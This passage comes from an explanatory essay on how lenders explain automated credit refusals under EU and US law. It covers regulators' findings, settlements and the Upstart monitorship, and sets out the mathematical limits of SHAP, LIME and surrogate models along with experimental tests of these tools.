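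The amended act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the new date unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, the exemption frees companies using these systems from everything in the act except its bans on certain practices, so an unchanged credit model from 2026 might never come under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The GDPR has no exemption for older systems. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR too, but those changes were still under negotiation when the AI amendments took effect in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

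### Factors, procedure and the effect of a change

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who explains | Whoever makes the automated decision, which can be a credit agency | The lender | The organisation that uses the system |
| Factors | Which personal data the company used | Not listed separately, but probably part of the logic | The main elements of the decision |
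| Procedure | The procedure and principles actually applied | The logic and risks of the automated processing | The system's role in the procedure |
| Effect of a change in the data | May be enough to make the explanation transparent and intelligible | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

A lender that operates in both the US and Europe could not safely use one explanation for all these duties. A US notice that gives "length of residence" as a reason can be lawful under Regulation B, but it does not describe a procedure, and a European customer could not tell from it whether moving house had helped or hurt. A European customer might instead learn that an extra €6,000 of income would have changed the decision. That could be true even if income was not one of the principal reasons for the refusal, because a large enough improvement in a minor factor can offset serious problems elsewhere. A US notice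 would still have to name those problems.

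## What examinations, settlements and monitors found

CFPB examiners have checked how some lenders get their reasons from opaque models, although the agency's manual does not include this check. The January 2025 edition of the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights*, which covers credit scoring models, reports their findings. The rest of the public record in the United States is limited, consisting mainly of a state settlement with a student lender, an investigation of the Apple Card and a private monitor's reports on the lending platform Upstart.

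### Auto lenders with a thousand variables

The lenders made car loans and scored applicants with machine learning models, some of which used more than a thousand variables. Examiners reviewed how the lenders chose the reasons to list in notices to applicants refused because of their scores. They found that the lenders had not validated that these processes produced accurate results, and directed the lenders to test and validate their methods. The CFPB published nothing indicating that examiners banned a method or a model.

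The examiners criticized a lack of evidence. The CFPB did not report any notice with a wrong reason, and a lender whose reasons were all correct could have received the same criticism if it had never checked them. The lender had the burden of proof, as it did under the CFPB's circulars, which have since been withdrawn. The examiners were a little clearer than the 2022 circular about what the lender had to prove. It had to show that its selection process produced accurate reasons, so evidence of a surrogate's fidelity alone would probably not have satisfied them.

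The CFPB went into much more detail about discrimination. At credit card lenders, its team used open-source software to build alternatives to the lenders' models that kept the same machine learning algorithm and credit strategy. For most of the models it reviewed, the team found an alternative that appeared to reduce disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well. The team evidently had the skills to test explanations too, but the CFPB describes no comparable work on them, such as recalculating the reasons given to a sample of refused applicants.

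The edition also did not disclose whether the auto lenders used SHAP, LIME or something else, or which reference population they chose. Even the number of lenders is unclear, because the CFPB refers to institutions in the plural to protect their anonymity, so "auto lenders" could mean one company. Examiners were still reviewing the lenders' reports on their validation work when the edition came out. Other lenders could therefore learn that having no validation was unacceptable, but not which validation the CFPB would accept.

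Lenders must still give accurate reasons, but federal examiners may now be less likely to test those reasons. In its *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau 2024*, the CFPB wrote that its fair lending work had "shifted significantly" since 2024 to follow the current administration's priorities. Orrick's *CFPB's 2024 fair lending report outlines new focus in fair lending oversight* (2026) dates the report's release to 23 December 2025.

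### Earnest's drop-down menu

States can also act against inaccurate notices. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The signed *Assurance of Discontinuance* gives an unusually concrete account of how wrong reasons can reach applicants. Earnest denied the allegations and denied breaking any law.

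According to the office, employees who declined an application chose between one and three reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu lacked educational factors that Earnest's models scored, such as the type of degree and the "cohort default rate", the average rate of loan defaults at the applicant's college. If the real reason was missing, employees picked another one. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the underwriting model had declined the application, without any insight into what that model had done.

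Only the automatic system's failures have much to do with opacity. Earnest's model for refinancing student loans began as a scorecard whose variables and weights people chose, so staff could in principle have read the reasons from it. The menu would have caused the same errors with an inherently interpretable model or a perfectly faithful surrogate, because it came after the score was calculated. To catch such errors, a validator has to compare the notice the applicant received with the score, not just test the explanation software.

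The gaps in the menu could also have hidden discrimination. The office alleged that the cohort default rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White applicants. An applicant whose notice named a different factor could not have known that their college's rate had counted against them.

Earnest agreed to adopt written policies on notices. The policies must include methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for underwriting and to confirm the accuracy of its systems for generating reasons. They must also make it possible to validate each reason on every notice. This last requirement goes further than anything the CFPB has published. It is also stricter than validating a method only on average, which could let a lender tolerate a small share of wrong notices.

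However, the office did not define "interpretable". If the word covers only models that people can read directly, Earnest could not comply by fitting a surrogate to an opaque model. If it also covers models that a lender can explain with suitable software, SHAP might be enough. The agreement also does not specify the comparison group needed to determine whether a reason is correct.

Earnest must also test its underwriting models for discrimination every year. It must keep records of each automated decision for four years, including the applicant's data, the model's prediction and how Earnest used that prediction. It must also keep an inventory of each model's parameters and the dates when the model was in use. With these records, someone could rerun an old application on the version of the model that refused it. But the required records, like those listed in the CFPB's manual, don't include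 the settings of the software that selects the reasons for a refusal.

The office will receive annual reports for three years after Earnest's first compliance report, but it has agreed to keep Earnest's confidential information private. The public may therefore never learn how Earnest validated its reasons. The agreement states that it is not an approval of Earnest's practices, and Earnest may not claim otherwise.

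### The Apple Card explanations

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He suggested that Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, used a "black box", and a customer service agent could not explain the difference to him. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021.

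The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination against women. In a separate, smaller check, it asked the bank to explain its decisions about people who had complained to the department of discrimination. The bank could name the factors behind every decision, such as credit score, income, debts or missed payments. The department concluded that the decisions appeared consistent with the bank's credit policy and that none of the factors was unlawful.

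That answered the charge that nobody could explain the decisions, but it was a weak test of whether the explanations were faithful. The department did not report how the bank had identified the factors, or whether anyone had changed one and rerun the model. Explanations based on credit score, income and debts would look consistent with almost any bank's policy, so an inaccurate surrogate could have passed the same check.

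The customers learned much less than the department did. The department said the law requires a lender to explain a denial, but not the credit limit or interest rate it gives to someone it approves. It found no violation here, but it criticised the bank's lack of transparency and thought better explanations could have avoided some of the confusion.

In June 2020 the bank and Apple introduced a programme for declined applicants that came close to a counterfactual explanation with a guarantee. The bank gave people invited to join step-by-step instructions, such as paying off overdue balances, and promised to approve them once they completed the steps satisfactorily. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card. Because of the promise, participants did not have to worry about whether the bank had described its model correctly. But they could not learn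 from it why the bank had declined their original application, so it could not replace the reasons in a notice.

### A monitor's use of surrogates and SHAP

Upstart provides a scoring model that banks use to make personal loans. In an application to the CFPB, Upstart (2020) described a model with more than 800 variables, trained on more than 9 million repayment events. Two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, objected that the model's use of educational data could disadvantage communities of colour. In December 2020 the groups and Upstart agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm published four reports titled *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*, in April 2021, November 2021, September 2022 and March 2024.

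Under the agreement, which the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) published, the monitor was to test the model's lending outcomes for discrimination. Its reports are therefore not evidence about whether the reasons given to refused applicants were accurate. They describe in unusual detail how outsiders used simpler models and SHAP to investigate an opaque model that lenders were using.

Relman Colfax examined whether any variable was a close proxy for a protected characteristic such as race, meaning that it helped the model solely or largely because it correlated with that characteristic. The firm trained simpler models to predict each characteristic from Upstart's variables and compared them with a baseline that guessed from the size of each group. It measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model correctly identifies more members of a group with fewer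 false alarms.

| Characteristic | Guessing from group sizes | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Age (62 or over) | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

Relman Colfax called this "surrogate modeling", but the simpler models predicted applicants' characteristics rather than Upstart's scores. They were therefore not surrogates for Upstart's model in the usual sense, and their results don't measure fidelity to it.

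The team judged the improvements for race and sex too small to matter, but not the improvement for age. This is not surprising, because many credit variables measure how long someone has had an account. The team then had Upstart's model trained separately on borrowers under 62 and on older borrowers, with and without the variables that predicted age best. If everyone in the data is under 62, a variable cannot improve predictions by revealing who is over 62. Removing the variables still had a small but statistically significant effect in at least one of the two groups, so they seemed to carry some information besides age.

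Relman Colfax then used SHAP to further check one category of non-traditional variables, which the public report does not identify. Upstart supplied SHAP values for a sample of 100,000 applicants. The average and median contributions were nearly identical for younger and older applicants, which would be unlikely if the variables were only proxies for age.

This is a reasonable use of SHAP. The question was about two large groups, so errors for individual applicants could partly cancel out, and other tests already supported the same conclusion. An adverse action notice has neither advantage, because the applicant gets a single explanation and nothing offsets an error in it. The public description also omits the reference population, so readers cannot judge how much it affected the result. The analysis does not amount to a regulator's approval of SHAP, because a law firm did it under a private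 agreement, using values supplied by the company it was monitoring.

Relman Colfax's tests could not rule out that Upstart's model used a proxy for race. A complex model can combine several harmless-looking variables into such a proxy, and the team could not see whether this one did. In November 2021 the team suggested that Upstart keep weighing this risk, and the possibility of a more interpretable model, against the benefits of its current model. For the first round of tests, the team had generic labels instead of names for most of the variables. Such labels are enough for measuring correlations, but they would make it very hard to judge whether a reason given to an applicant made sense.

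In September 2022 the monitor described an alternative model that would probably have been viable and would have reduced disparities for Black applicants, but Upstart had updated its own model before the monitor finished its analysis. Upstart later adopted most of the monitor's recommendations, but the two never agreed on how much accuracy a lender should give up for a less discriminatory model.

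In its final report, Relman Colfax asked regulators to publish which testing methods they found effective and which they did not, and suggested doing so in *Supervisory Highlights*. Ten months later, in the January 2025 edition, the CFPB did some of this for methods of testing for discrimination, but not for methods of testing the selection of reasons.

### How much silence is worth

No public decision in the United States or Europe appears to endorse SHAP, LIME or a particular surrogate method for explaining credit decisions. The closest is probably the CJEU's favourable remark about counterfactual explanations. No published court ruling or enforcement case from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested reasons produced by these methods either. Upstart faced a new lawsuit in April 2026, but Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) reports that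 an investor brought it over statements about the performance of the company's latest model, not over the reasons for refusals.

Lenders and vendors may be tempted to treat the lack of objections as approval. How much it tells them depends on how often examiners look. Let *p* be the probability, before an examination, that a lender's explanation method is sound. Let *t* be the chance that examiners test the method, and *d* the chance that a test exposes an unsound one. If examiners never criticise a sound method, then after an examination without criticism

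$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{no criticism})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-td)}$$

The following figures are made up but plausible. If half of all methods are sound, examiners test one in ten, and a test exposes 80% of the unsound ones, then the absence of a reported problem raises the probability that a method is sound only from 50% to 52%. If examiners tested every method, it would rise to 83%. The CFPB has not published how often its examiners test how lenders select reasons, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth. The auto lenders' experience suggests caution, since they had been using unvalidated processes until examiners looked.

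Outsiders learn even less than the lender does. The CFPB does not name the lenders it criticises in *Supervisory Highlights*, so the absence of a lender's name there is no evidence about that lender's methods. Most supervision never becomes public in any other form. Orrick's summary of the CFPB's work in 2024 mentions three public enforcement actions on fair lending.

The CFPB gave Upstart no-action letters in 2017 and 2020. Relman Colfax describes such a letter as a non-binding statement that the agency has no present intention of taking action. That falls short of approving the model and everything that came with it. The legal uncertainty Upstart raised in its 2020 application was about discrimination. The 2020 letter also depended on a plan for assessing the model's risks, which required Upstart to provide technical documentation and report significant changes before making them. According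 to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues new no action letter to Upstart* (2020), the plan contains confidential information that the CFPB may not disclose.

Settlements are limited in a different way, because both sides may prefer a compromise to the cost and risk of a trial, so the terms do not establish what a court would have required. Earnest's duty to make every reason checkable binds only Earnest. It is a good standard that other lenders could adopt voluntarily, but Massachusetts has not ruled that the law requires it.

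## What mathematics guarantees and rules out

CFPB examiners told auto lenders to validate how they chose reasons for refusals but published no test for doing so. Mathematics can help with this validation. Some properties of an explanation method can be proved, so a lender only has to check that its software calculates correctly. Other properties are impossible for whole families of methods, so a lender that claims them is overclaiming.

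### What the guarantees cover

Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output for an applicant and its average output in the reference population. Two inputs get the same value if adding either one to any set of the other inputs changes the output by the same amount. An input that never changes the output gets a value of zero.

An applicant cannot work out what to change from any of this. Suppose a model deducts 100 points from anyone with a recent default, a recent bankruptcy or both, and 40 points from anyone with high utilisation. The lender refuses people who lose more than 110 points. An applicant with all three problems loses 140. If the baseline is someone with none of these problems, the Shapley values (with the sign reversed) are 50 for the default, 50 for the bankruptcy and 40 for utilisation.

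These numbers satisfy every guarantee. But removing the default would not raise the applicant's score, because the bankruptcy triggers the same deduction. Lowering utilisation, which ranks last, would get the loan approved. If the lender listed only the top two reasons, it would leave out the only problem that would change the decision if the applicant fixed it and nothing else.

### Two inputs that always agree

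When inputs are correlated, the analyst's definition of an "unknown" input can decide whether a factor appears in the explanation at all.

Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. In the population, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. We want to explain the output for an applicant with $x_1=x_2=1$. One version of SHAP, usually called interventional, draws the unknown input from the whole population, which breaks the correlation. The conditional version draws it only from people who share the applicant's known values, which preserves the correlation.

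| Known inputs | Expected output, correlation broken | Expected output, correlation kept |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the third row. If we keep the correlation, learning $x_2$ reveals $x_1$ and therefore the output. Averaging over the two orders in which we can learn the inputs gives

$$\text{broken:}\quad \phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0.5,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.5-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0$$

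$$\text{kept:}\quad \phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25$$

Both pairs add up to the gap of 0.5. However, Regulation B requires a lender's reasons to relate to factors it actually scored. This model never scored $x_2$, so only the version that breaks the correlation complies. If $x_2$ were the applicant's neighbourhood, the other version could list neighbourhood as a reason on the lender's notice even though the model had never received an address.

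Breaking the correlation has a cost, which becomes clear if we compare three models that give every real applicant the same output.

| Model | $\phi_1,\ \phi_2$ with correlation broken | $\phi_1,\ \phi_2$ with correlation kept |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $x_2$ | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The outputs of these models differ only for someone with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, and no such person exists. In a real credit file, the equivalent might be a 19-year-old with a 20-year-old account. The training data include no one like that, so the model's output is close to arbitrary, yet it still enters the average. The lender will name only factors its model uses, but their order may depend partly on the model's outputs for impossible people.

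As the last row shows, a lender that records nearly the same fact in two inputs splits the credit between them, so a strong factor could drop out of the top four. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that SHAP can fail a consistency test when one input duplicates another. Treating $x_1$ and $x_2$ as a single factor helps, because that factor gets 0.5 for all three models under both versions. But the lender then needs a name for the group that is specific enough for a notice.

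### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued for years about which version is correct. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend breaking the correlation between inputs for almost every purpose, because keeping it confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland favor keeping it for risk management, arguing that the interventional version evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, which can produce implausibly large contributions for highly correlated inputs.

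Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that analysts should break the correlation when they want to explain a particular model ("true to the model") and keep it when they want to learn about the world ("true to the data"). To illustrate the second purpose, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional version identified more of the 40 because it gave credit to genes correlated with the ones the model used.

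To illustrate the first purpose, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features using both versions. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages, one after another in ranked order, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

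This result was almost inevitable, because setting a feature to its average changes a linear model's output by exactly the size of that feature's interventional contribution. The experiment therefore adds little to the argument, but Chen and colleagues are still right about refusals, since applicants are entitled to reasons that reflect the model used to refuse them.

The conditional version is useful in testing for discrimination. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without body mass index, and the conditional version still assigned credit to body mass index when they included it in the explanation. If a validator did the same with race and a lending model, the result could show that the scores track race even though race is not an input. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes this as a dispute over whether indirect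 influence should count. It often should count for a validator, but a notice that listed race as a scored factor would be false.

A lender could also report both versions. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes separating the part of a contribution that comes from the model from the part that comes from dependence between inputs. At a minimum, a lender should record which version it used, because "SHAP" can refer to either. Chen and colleagues point out that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the correlation between inputs kept, but in practice approximated it by breaking that correlation.

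### When an attribution is no better than a guess

Even the right version does not show what would happen if the applicant's income rose. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result about this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that, like SHAP, are complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's contribution depends only on its own function.

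In their setting, a user looks at an attribution and tries to decide between two hypotheses about the model near one applicant, for example that the score rises with income or that it falls. Specificity is the user's chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

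$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignored the explanation and tossed a coin would achieve equality, so the attribution offers no guarantee beyond guessing.

For example, if a model's only input is income, the attribution for income is the applicant's score minus the average score. Suppose two such models both give 500 points to someone who earns £30,000, and both have an average score of 520. The attribution is −20 in both models. But near £30,000, an extra £1,000 could add 3 points in one model and remove 3 in the other, provided the models also differ at other incomes so that their averages stay equal. An auditor therefore couldn't use the attribution to tell the two models apart.

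The proof assumes that the reference population includes people whose value for the input lies outside the range of changes under discussion, which is nearly always true of income. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with suitable behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition. Tree ensembles don't meet it exactly, because their outputs change in steps, but a large ensemble can come very close.

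The theorem concerns worst cases, but Bilodeau and colleagues also offer some evidence that SHAP often does poorly on typical models. They prove that the attribution has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the models in one very simple family of curves. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit approvals, and used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients, which measure the model's slope at the applicant's own values, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably.

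If the model is linear, the attribution identifies its behaviour correctly. For sufficiently small changes, the gradient is reliable. The user can also test the model by running it repeatedly. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a fairly smooth model responds to 5% changes in ten features. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, but a lender that wants to check one proposed change to one loan file needs only one.

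US notices don't have to predict the effect of a change, so the theorem is less damaging to them than it may appear. But it does rule out reading "income: −20" as a promise that more income would help. That matters more in Europe, where the explanation a customer receives may be the effect of a change.

### An input the decision did not need

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, object that Shapley values can credit inputs that had no bearing on the decision. They start from sufficient sets of inputs, meaning sets that guarantee the same decision when fixed at the applicant's values, whatever the other inputs are. A sufficient set is minimal if no input can be removed without making it insufficient. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set.

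They prove that, for any number of yes-or-no inputs from four upwards, there are models and cases in which an irrelevant input gets the largest Shapley value. Relevant inputs can also get zero. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example with two inputs:

- if $x_1=1$, the output is 1;
- if $x_1=0$, the output is 1.5 when $x_2=1$ and −0.5 when $x_2=0$.

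Suppose all four combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equally common in a population, and one person has $x_1=x_2=1$. Knowing that $x_1=1$ is enough to determine this person's output, yet $x_1$ has a Shapley value of 0 and $x_2$ has one of 0.25. Learning $x_1$ first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, but learning it after $x_2$ lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is the average of these two changes, which cancel.

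The inputs in this example are independent, so breaking correlations makes no difference. A decision tree that tested $x_1$ first would reach its answer without using $x_2$. The interventional version guarantees zero credit only for inputs that the model never uses for anyone. It can still credit a factor that the model did not use for this applicant, and that factor would fit poorly in a list of factors "actually scored".

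The Shapley value here correctly divides the gap between this person's output and the average. It is misleading only as an account of what determined the output, which Huang and Marques-Silva assume is what people want from an explanation. That assumption is probably right for a refused applicant.

Their theorem does not establish how often the problem occurs. They treat every combination of inputs as equally likely, which is untrue of loan applicants. They also prove lower bounds on the number of affected models, but they call these bounds loose. As the number of inputs grows, the share of all possible models that the bounds cover shrinks toward zero. Létoffé and colleagues report that the flaw extends to models with continuous inputs and smooth outputs, so a lender cannot dismiss it as specific to yes-or-no inputs.

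*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaw entirely to the amounts that SHAP divides, not to Shapley's rule for dividing them. Its proposed replacement gives a set of inputs the value 1 if it is sufficient for the decision and 0 if it isn't, where SHAP would use an expected output. In the example above, $x_1$ then gets all the credit. For the applicant with a default, a bankruptcy and high utilisation, the highest score would go to utilisation, the problem whose repair would have changed the decision. Utilisation would score 2/3 and the others 1/6 each, because utilisation is part of every sufficient set.

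Létoffé and colleagues compared this method's rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that equals 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top few inputs. Average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for iris flower data. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which overstates the disagreement, and low overlap alone can't show which method is right. The new scores no longer measure points, and for complex models the software checks sufficiency only on a sample of cases. Still, a lender could use the scores to catch refusals in which SHAP's leading factor played no part.

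### The same data, a different reason

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, May 2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be at once faithful to the model, stable when a lender retrains it, and complete in the sense of ranking every pair of inputs. Completeness means something different in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. Caraker and colleagues checked their proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

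If income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, training can produce one model that relies mostly on income and an equally good one that relies mostly on the ratio. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and the ratio first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it declares the two features tied, and then it is no longer complete.

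Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 separately trained models and reporting a tie when the evidence does not show which of two inputs ranks higher.

They conclude that the reason on a US adverse action notice could depend on a coin flip, but their theorem ranks inputs by importance across a whole population, while a notice concerns one applicant. More importantly, if a lender retrains its model and the new one relies on a different input, the reason ought to change. The lender must give the reasons of the model it used, and an average over 25 models would describe their consensus instead. The theorem matters more to a validator, who should hesitate to call a model conceptually sound because it ranks income first if retraining might change that ranking.

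### Rudin's dilemma

As outlined earlier, Rudin argues that a surrogate either makes the opaque model unnecessary or is wrong somewhere. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, adds that if a surrogate differs from the model often enough, people cannot trust the surrogate and therefore cannot trust the model.

The first half holds only if the matching surrogate is short enough to read, as we saw with exact decision trees. The second half assumes that a surrogate that is wrong somewhere is unfit for any use, which *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) rejects. Scientific models also simplify, and they still help people understand the world as long as users know where the simplifications fail and someone has bounded and validated the errors. On this view, a readable model, like a surrogate, only approximates something more complicated.

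The comparison with science is persuasive for validators. A surrogate that matches a model for 95% of applicants can show which inputs to investigate, and a validator can then test them on the model itself. The comparison is less persuasive for notices, because a surrogate that gets the reasons wrong misstates how the lender decided. A readable scorecard used to make the decision explains it accurately, even if it predicts defaults badly.

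A lender can easily deal with errors where the surrogate and the model disagree, because it has both outputs for every refused applicant and can avoid using the surrogate in those cases. But if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal for every real applicant, a surrogate that outputs $x_2$ for a model that outputs $x_1$ will match the model every time and still give the wrong reason. The gap between fidelity and faithfulness is therefore a more serious objection than Rudin's dilemma, which focuses on mismatched outputs.

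The same objection applies to *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), which tries to measure what explanations lose by building a predictor from a model's explanations and comparing its accuracy with the model's. The gap was small on the datasets studied, which the paper takes as some evidence against Rudin. This result suggests that explanations can retain most of a model's information about outcomes. However, a predictor built on $x_2$ would be just as accurate as one built on $x_1$, so a small gap doesn't prove that the explanations identify the right inputs.

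*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposal to ban opaque models from high-stakes decisions unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. That would be extremely hard to prove. Regulators could more reasonably expect a lender to make a serious attempt to build an interpretable model and publish how it compares with the opaque one. This resembles the ECB's demand that performance justify complexity.

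### Models with exact reasons

Lenders can avoid much of this trouble by constraining the model before they train it. An additive model has the form

$$f(x)=a_0+\sum_j a_j(x_j)$$

where each $a_j$ is a curve that the lender can plot. As with a scorecard, an input's contribution relative to a reference population is exact, in this case $a_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[a_j(X_j)]$, and no surrogate is involved. The lender still has to choose between the CFPB's two comparison groups.

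In an additive model, the curves matter as much as the contributions. The single-input models that SHAP failed on earlier are also additive, and a contribution of −20 on its own would be just as uninformative here. But a lender can look at the model's curve for income and see whether £34,000 gets more points than £30,000.

A monotone constraint fixes in advance which way an input can move the score. If a lender requires that the score never fall as income rises, more income cannot hurt an applicant whose other details stay the same. It might not help either, because the score could be flat over that range of income. Lenders can impose this constraint on opaque models too. It removes one of the uncertainties in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem but doesn't make the model readable.

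Some effects depend on two inputs together, such as a deduction for high utilisation combined with a missed payment. The lender can add terms of the form $a_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$ for a few such pairs. The reasons are then nearly exact, because only the pair terms need a convention for dividing their effect between the two inputs, and the lender can often avoid needing one by naming both.

Constraints do not solve the problem of correlated inputs. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated, training could produce any of the additive models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $(x_1+x_2)/2$. The lender's reasons will be true of the model it uses, but an equally accurate model would have given the applicant a different reason. A validator would also struggle to understand a model with 800 curves by reading it, although the lender can still find the four largest shortfalls exactly.

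Credit scoring suits constrained models better than most uses of machine learning. The inputs usually have names that people understand, and for many, such as missed payments, lenders have good reason to expect an effect in one direction. Rudin's premise that a readable model can predict about as well as an opaque one is therefore plausible here, but it is an empirical claim that none of these theorems can establish.

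## What experiments on credit models found

Only experiments can establish whether readable credit models predict as well as opaque ones, or how often explanation tools give the wrong reasons on realistic data. FinRegLab and two Stanford Business School professors ran the most detailed public test of these tools. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) gave several vendors the same credit models, asked each to explain the same refusals, and checked the explanations against the models.

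### The FinRegLab and Stanford study

The AI vendors were Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The research team added open-source versions of SHAP and LIME. The Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and the investment firm Flourish Ventures funded the study. Blattner and colleagues thank reviewers including Scott Lundberg, the co-inventor of SHAP, and two partners at Relman Colfax, the law firm that monitored Upstart. State and federal regulators observed the advisory board's meetings, but this does not mean that they endorsed the results. The study does not identify which vendor produced which result, so no vendor can cite it as proof that its product works.

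The data came from a credit bureau and covered about 650,000 people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The models predicted whether someone would fall seriously behind on a card, have card debt written off or go bankrupt within two years. Two "simple" models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used the same 44 features. Two "complex" models, a larger neural network and an ensemble of decision trees built with the XGBoost software, used all 652.

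The team treated anyone with a predicted default risk above 10% as refused and sampled 3,000 such people. For each person, the tools had to list the four features that contributed most to the refusal. Blattner and colleagues then ran two tests of what they call fidelity, meaning a tool's ability to pick features that matter to the model's predictions. This is closer to faithfulness.

The neighbour test checked whether the model would approve another applicant with nearly the same values on the four listed features. If those features account for the refusal, the model should usually refuse both applicants. The change test reran the model after moving the listed features in a favourable direction. Both tests were repeated with four features chosen at random.

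| | SHAP, ranked by signed value | LIME | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models: neighbours approved | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Complex models: change in predicted default risk (percentage points) | −4 | +1 | 0 |
| Complex models: applicants moved to approval | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Logistic regression: neighbours approved | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Logistic regression: change in predicted default risk (percentage points) | −7 | −12 | +1 |
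| Logistic regression: applicants moved to approval | 9% | 16% | 2% |

On the complex models, LIME was barely better than picking features at random. SHAP did well only when the user ranked features by signed value, which put the features that raised the applicant's risk most at the top of the list. Two of the six SHAP responses ranked features by absolute value instead, so a long credit history that counted strongly in an applicant's favour could appear among the reasons for refusing them. With those two responses, the model would have approved roughly a fifth of the neighbours.

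Two of the three LIME responses also ignored the sign, which makes the comparison with SHAP somewhat unfair to LIME. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because even with the best LIME response, the model would have approved 20% of neighbours on average, compared with 6% for the worst signed SHAP response.

The change test gives better evidence of faithfulness. A feature that the model ignores can pass the neighbour test if it is closely correlated with one the model uses, but changing it would have no effect on the model's output. Blattner and colleagues also changed the features most closely correlated with the listed ones. On both complex models, changing the features listed by each of the four signed SHAP responses had a larger effect than changing their substitutes.

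However, the change test favours methods that estimate the effect of a change. LIME estimates this effect near the applicant, whereas SHAP compares the applicant with a reference population. That may be why a LIME response came first on the logistic regression, cutting the average predicted risk by 19 points, compared with 17 for the best SHAP response.

Blattner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knew the true reasons for these refusals, so they could rank the tools and compare them with random choice but couldn't estimate what share of notices would be wrong. They also had to withhold the names of some features from the vendors, and nobody translated the features into the wording of a notice, the step at which Earnest's drop-down menu caused errors.

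### Different reasons for the same applicant

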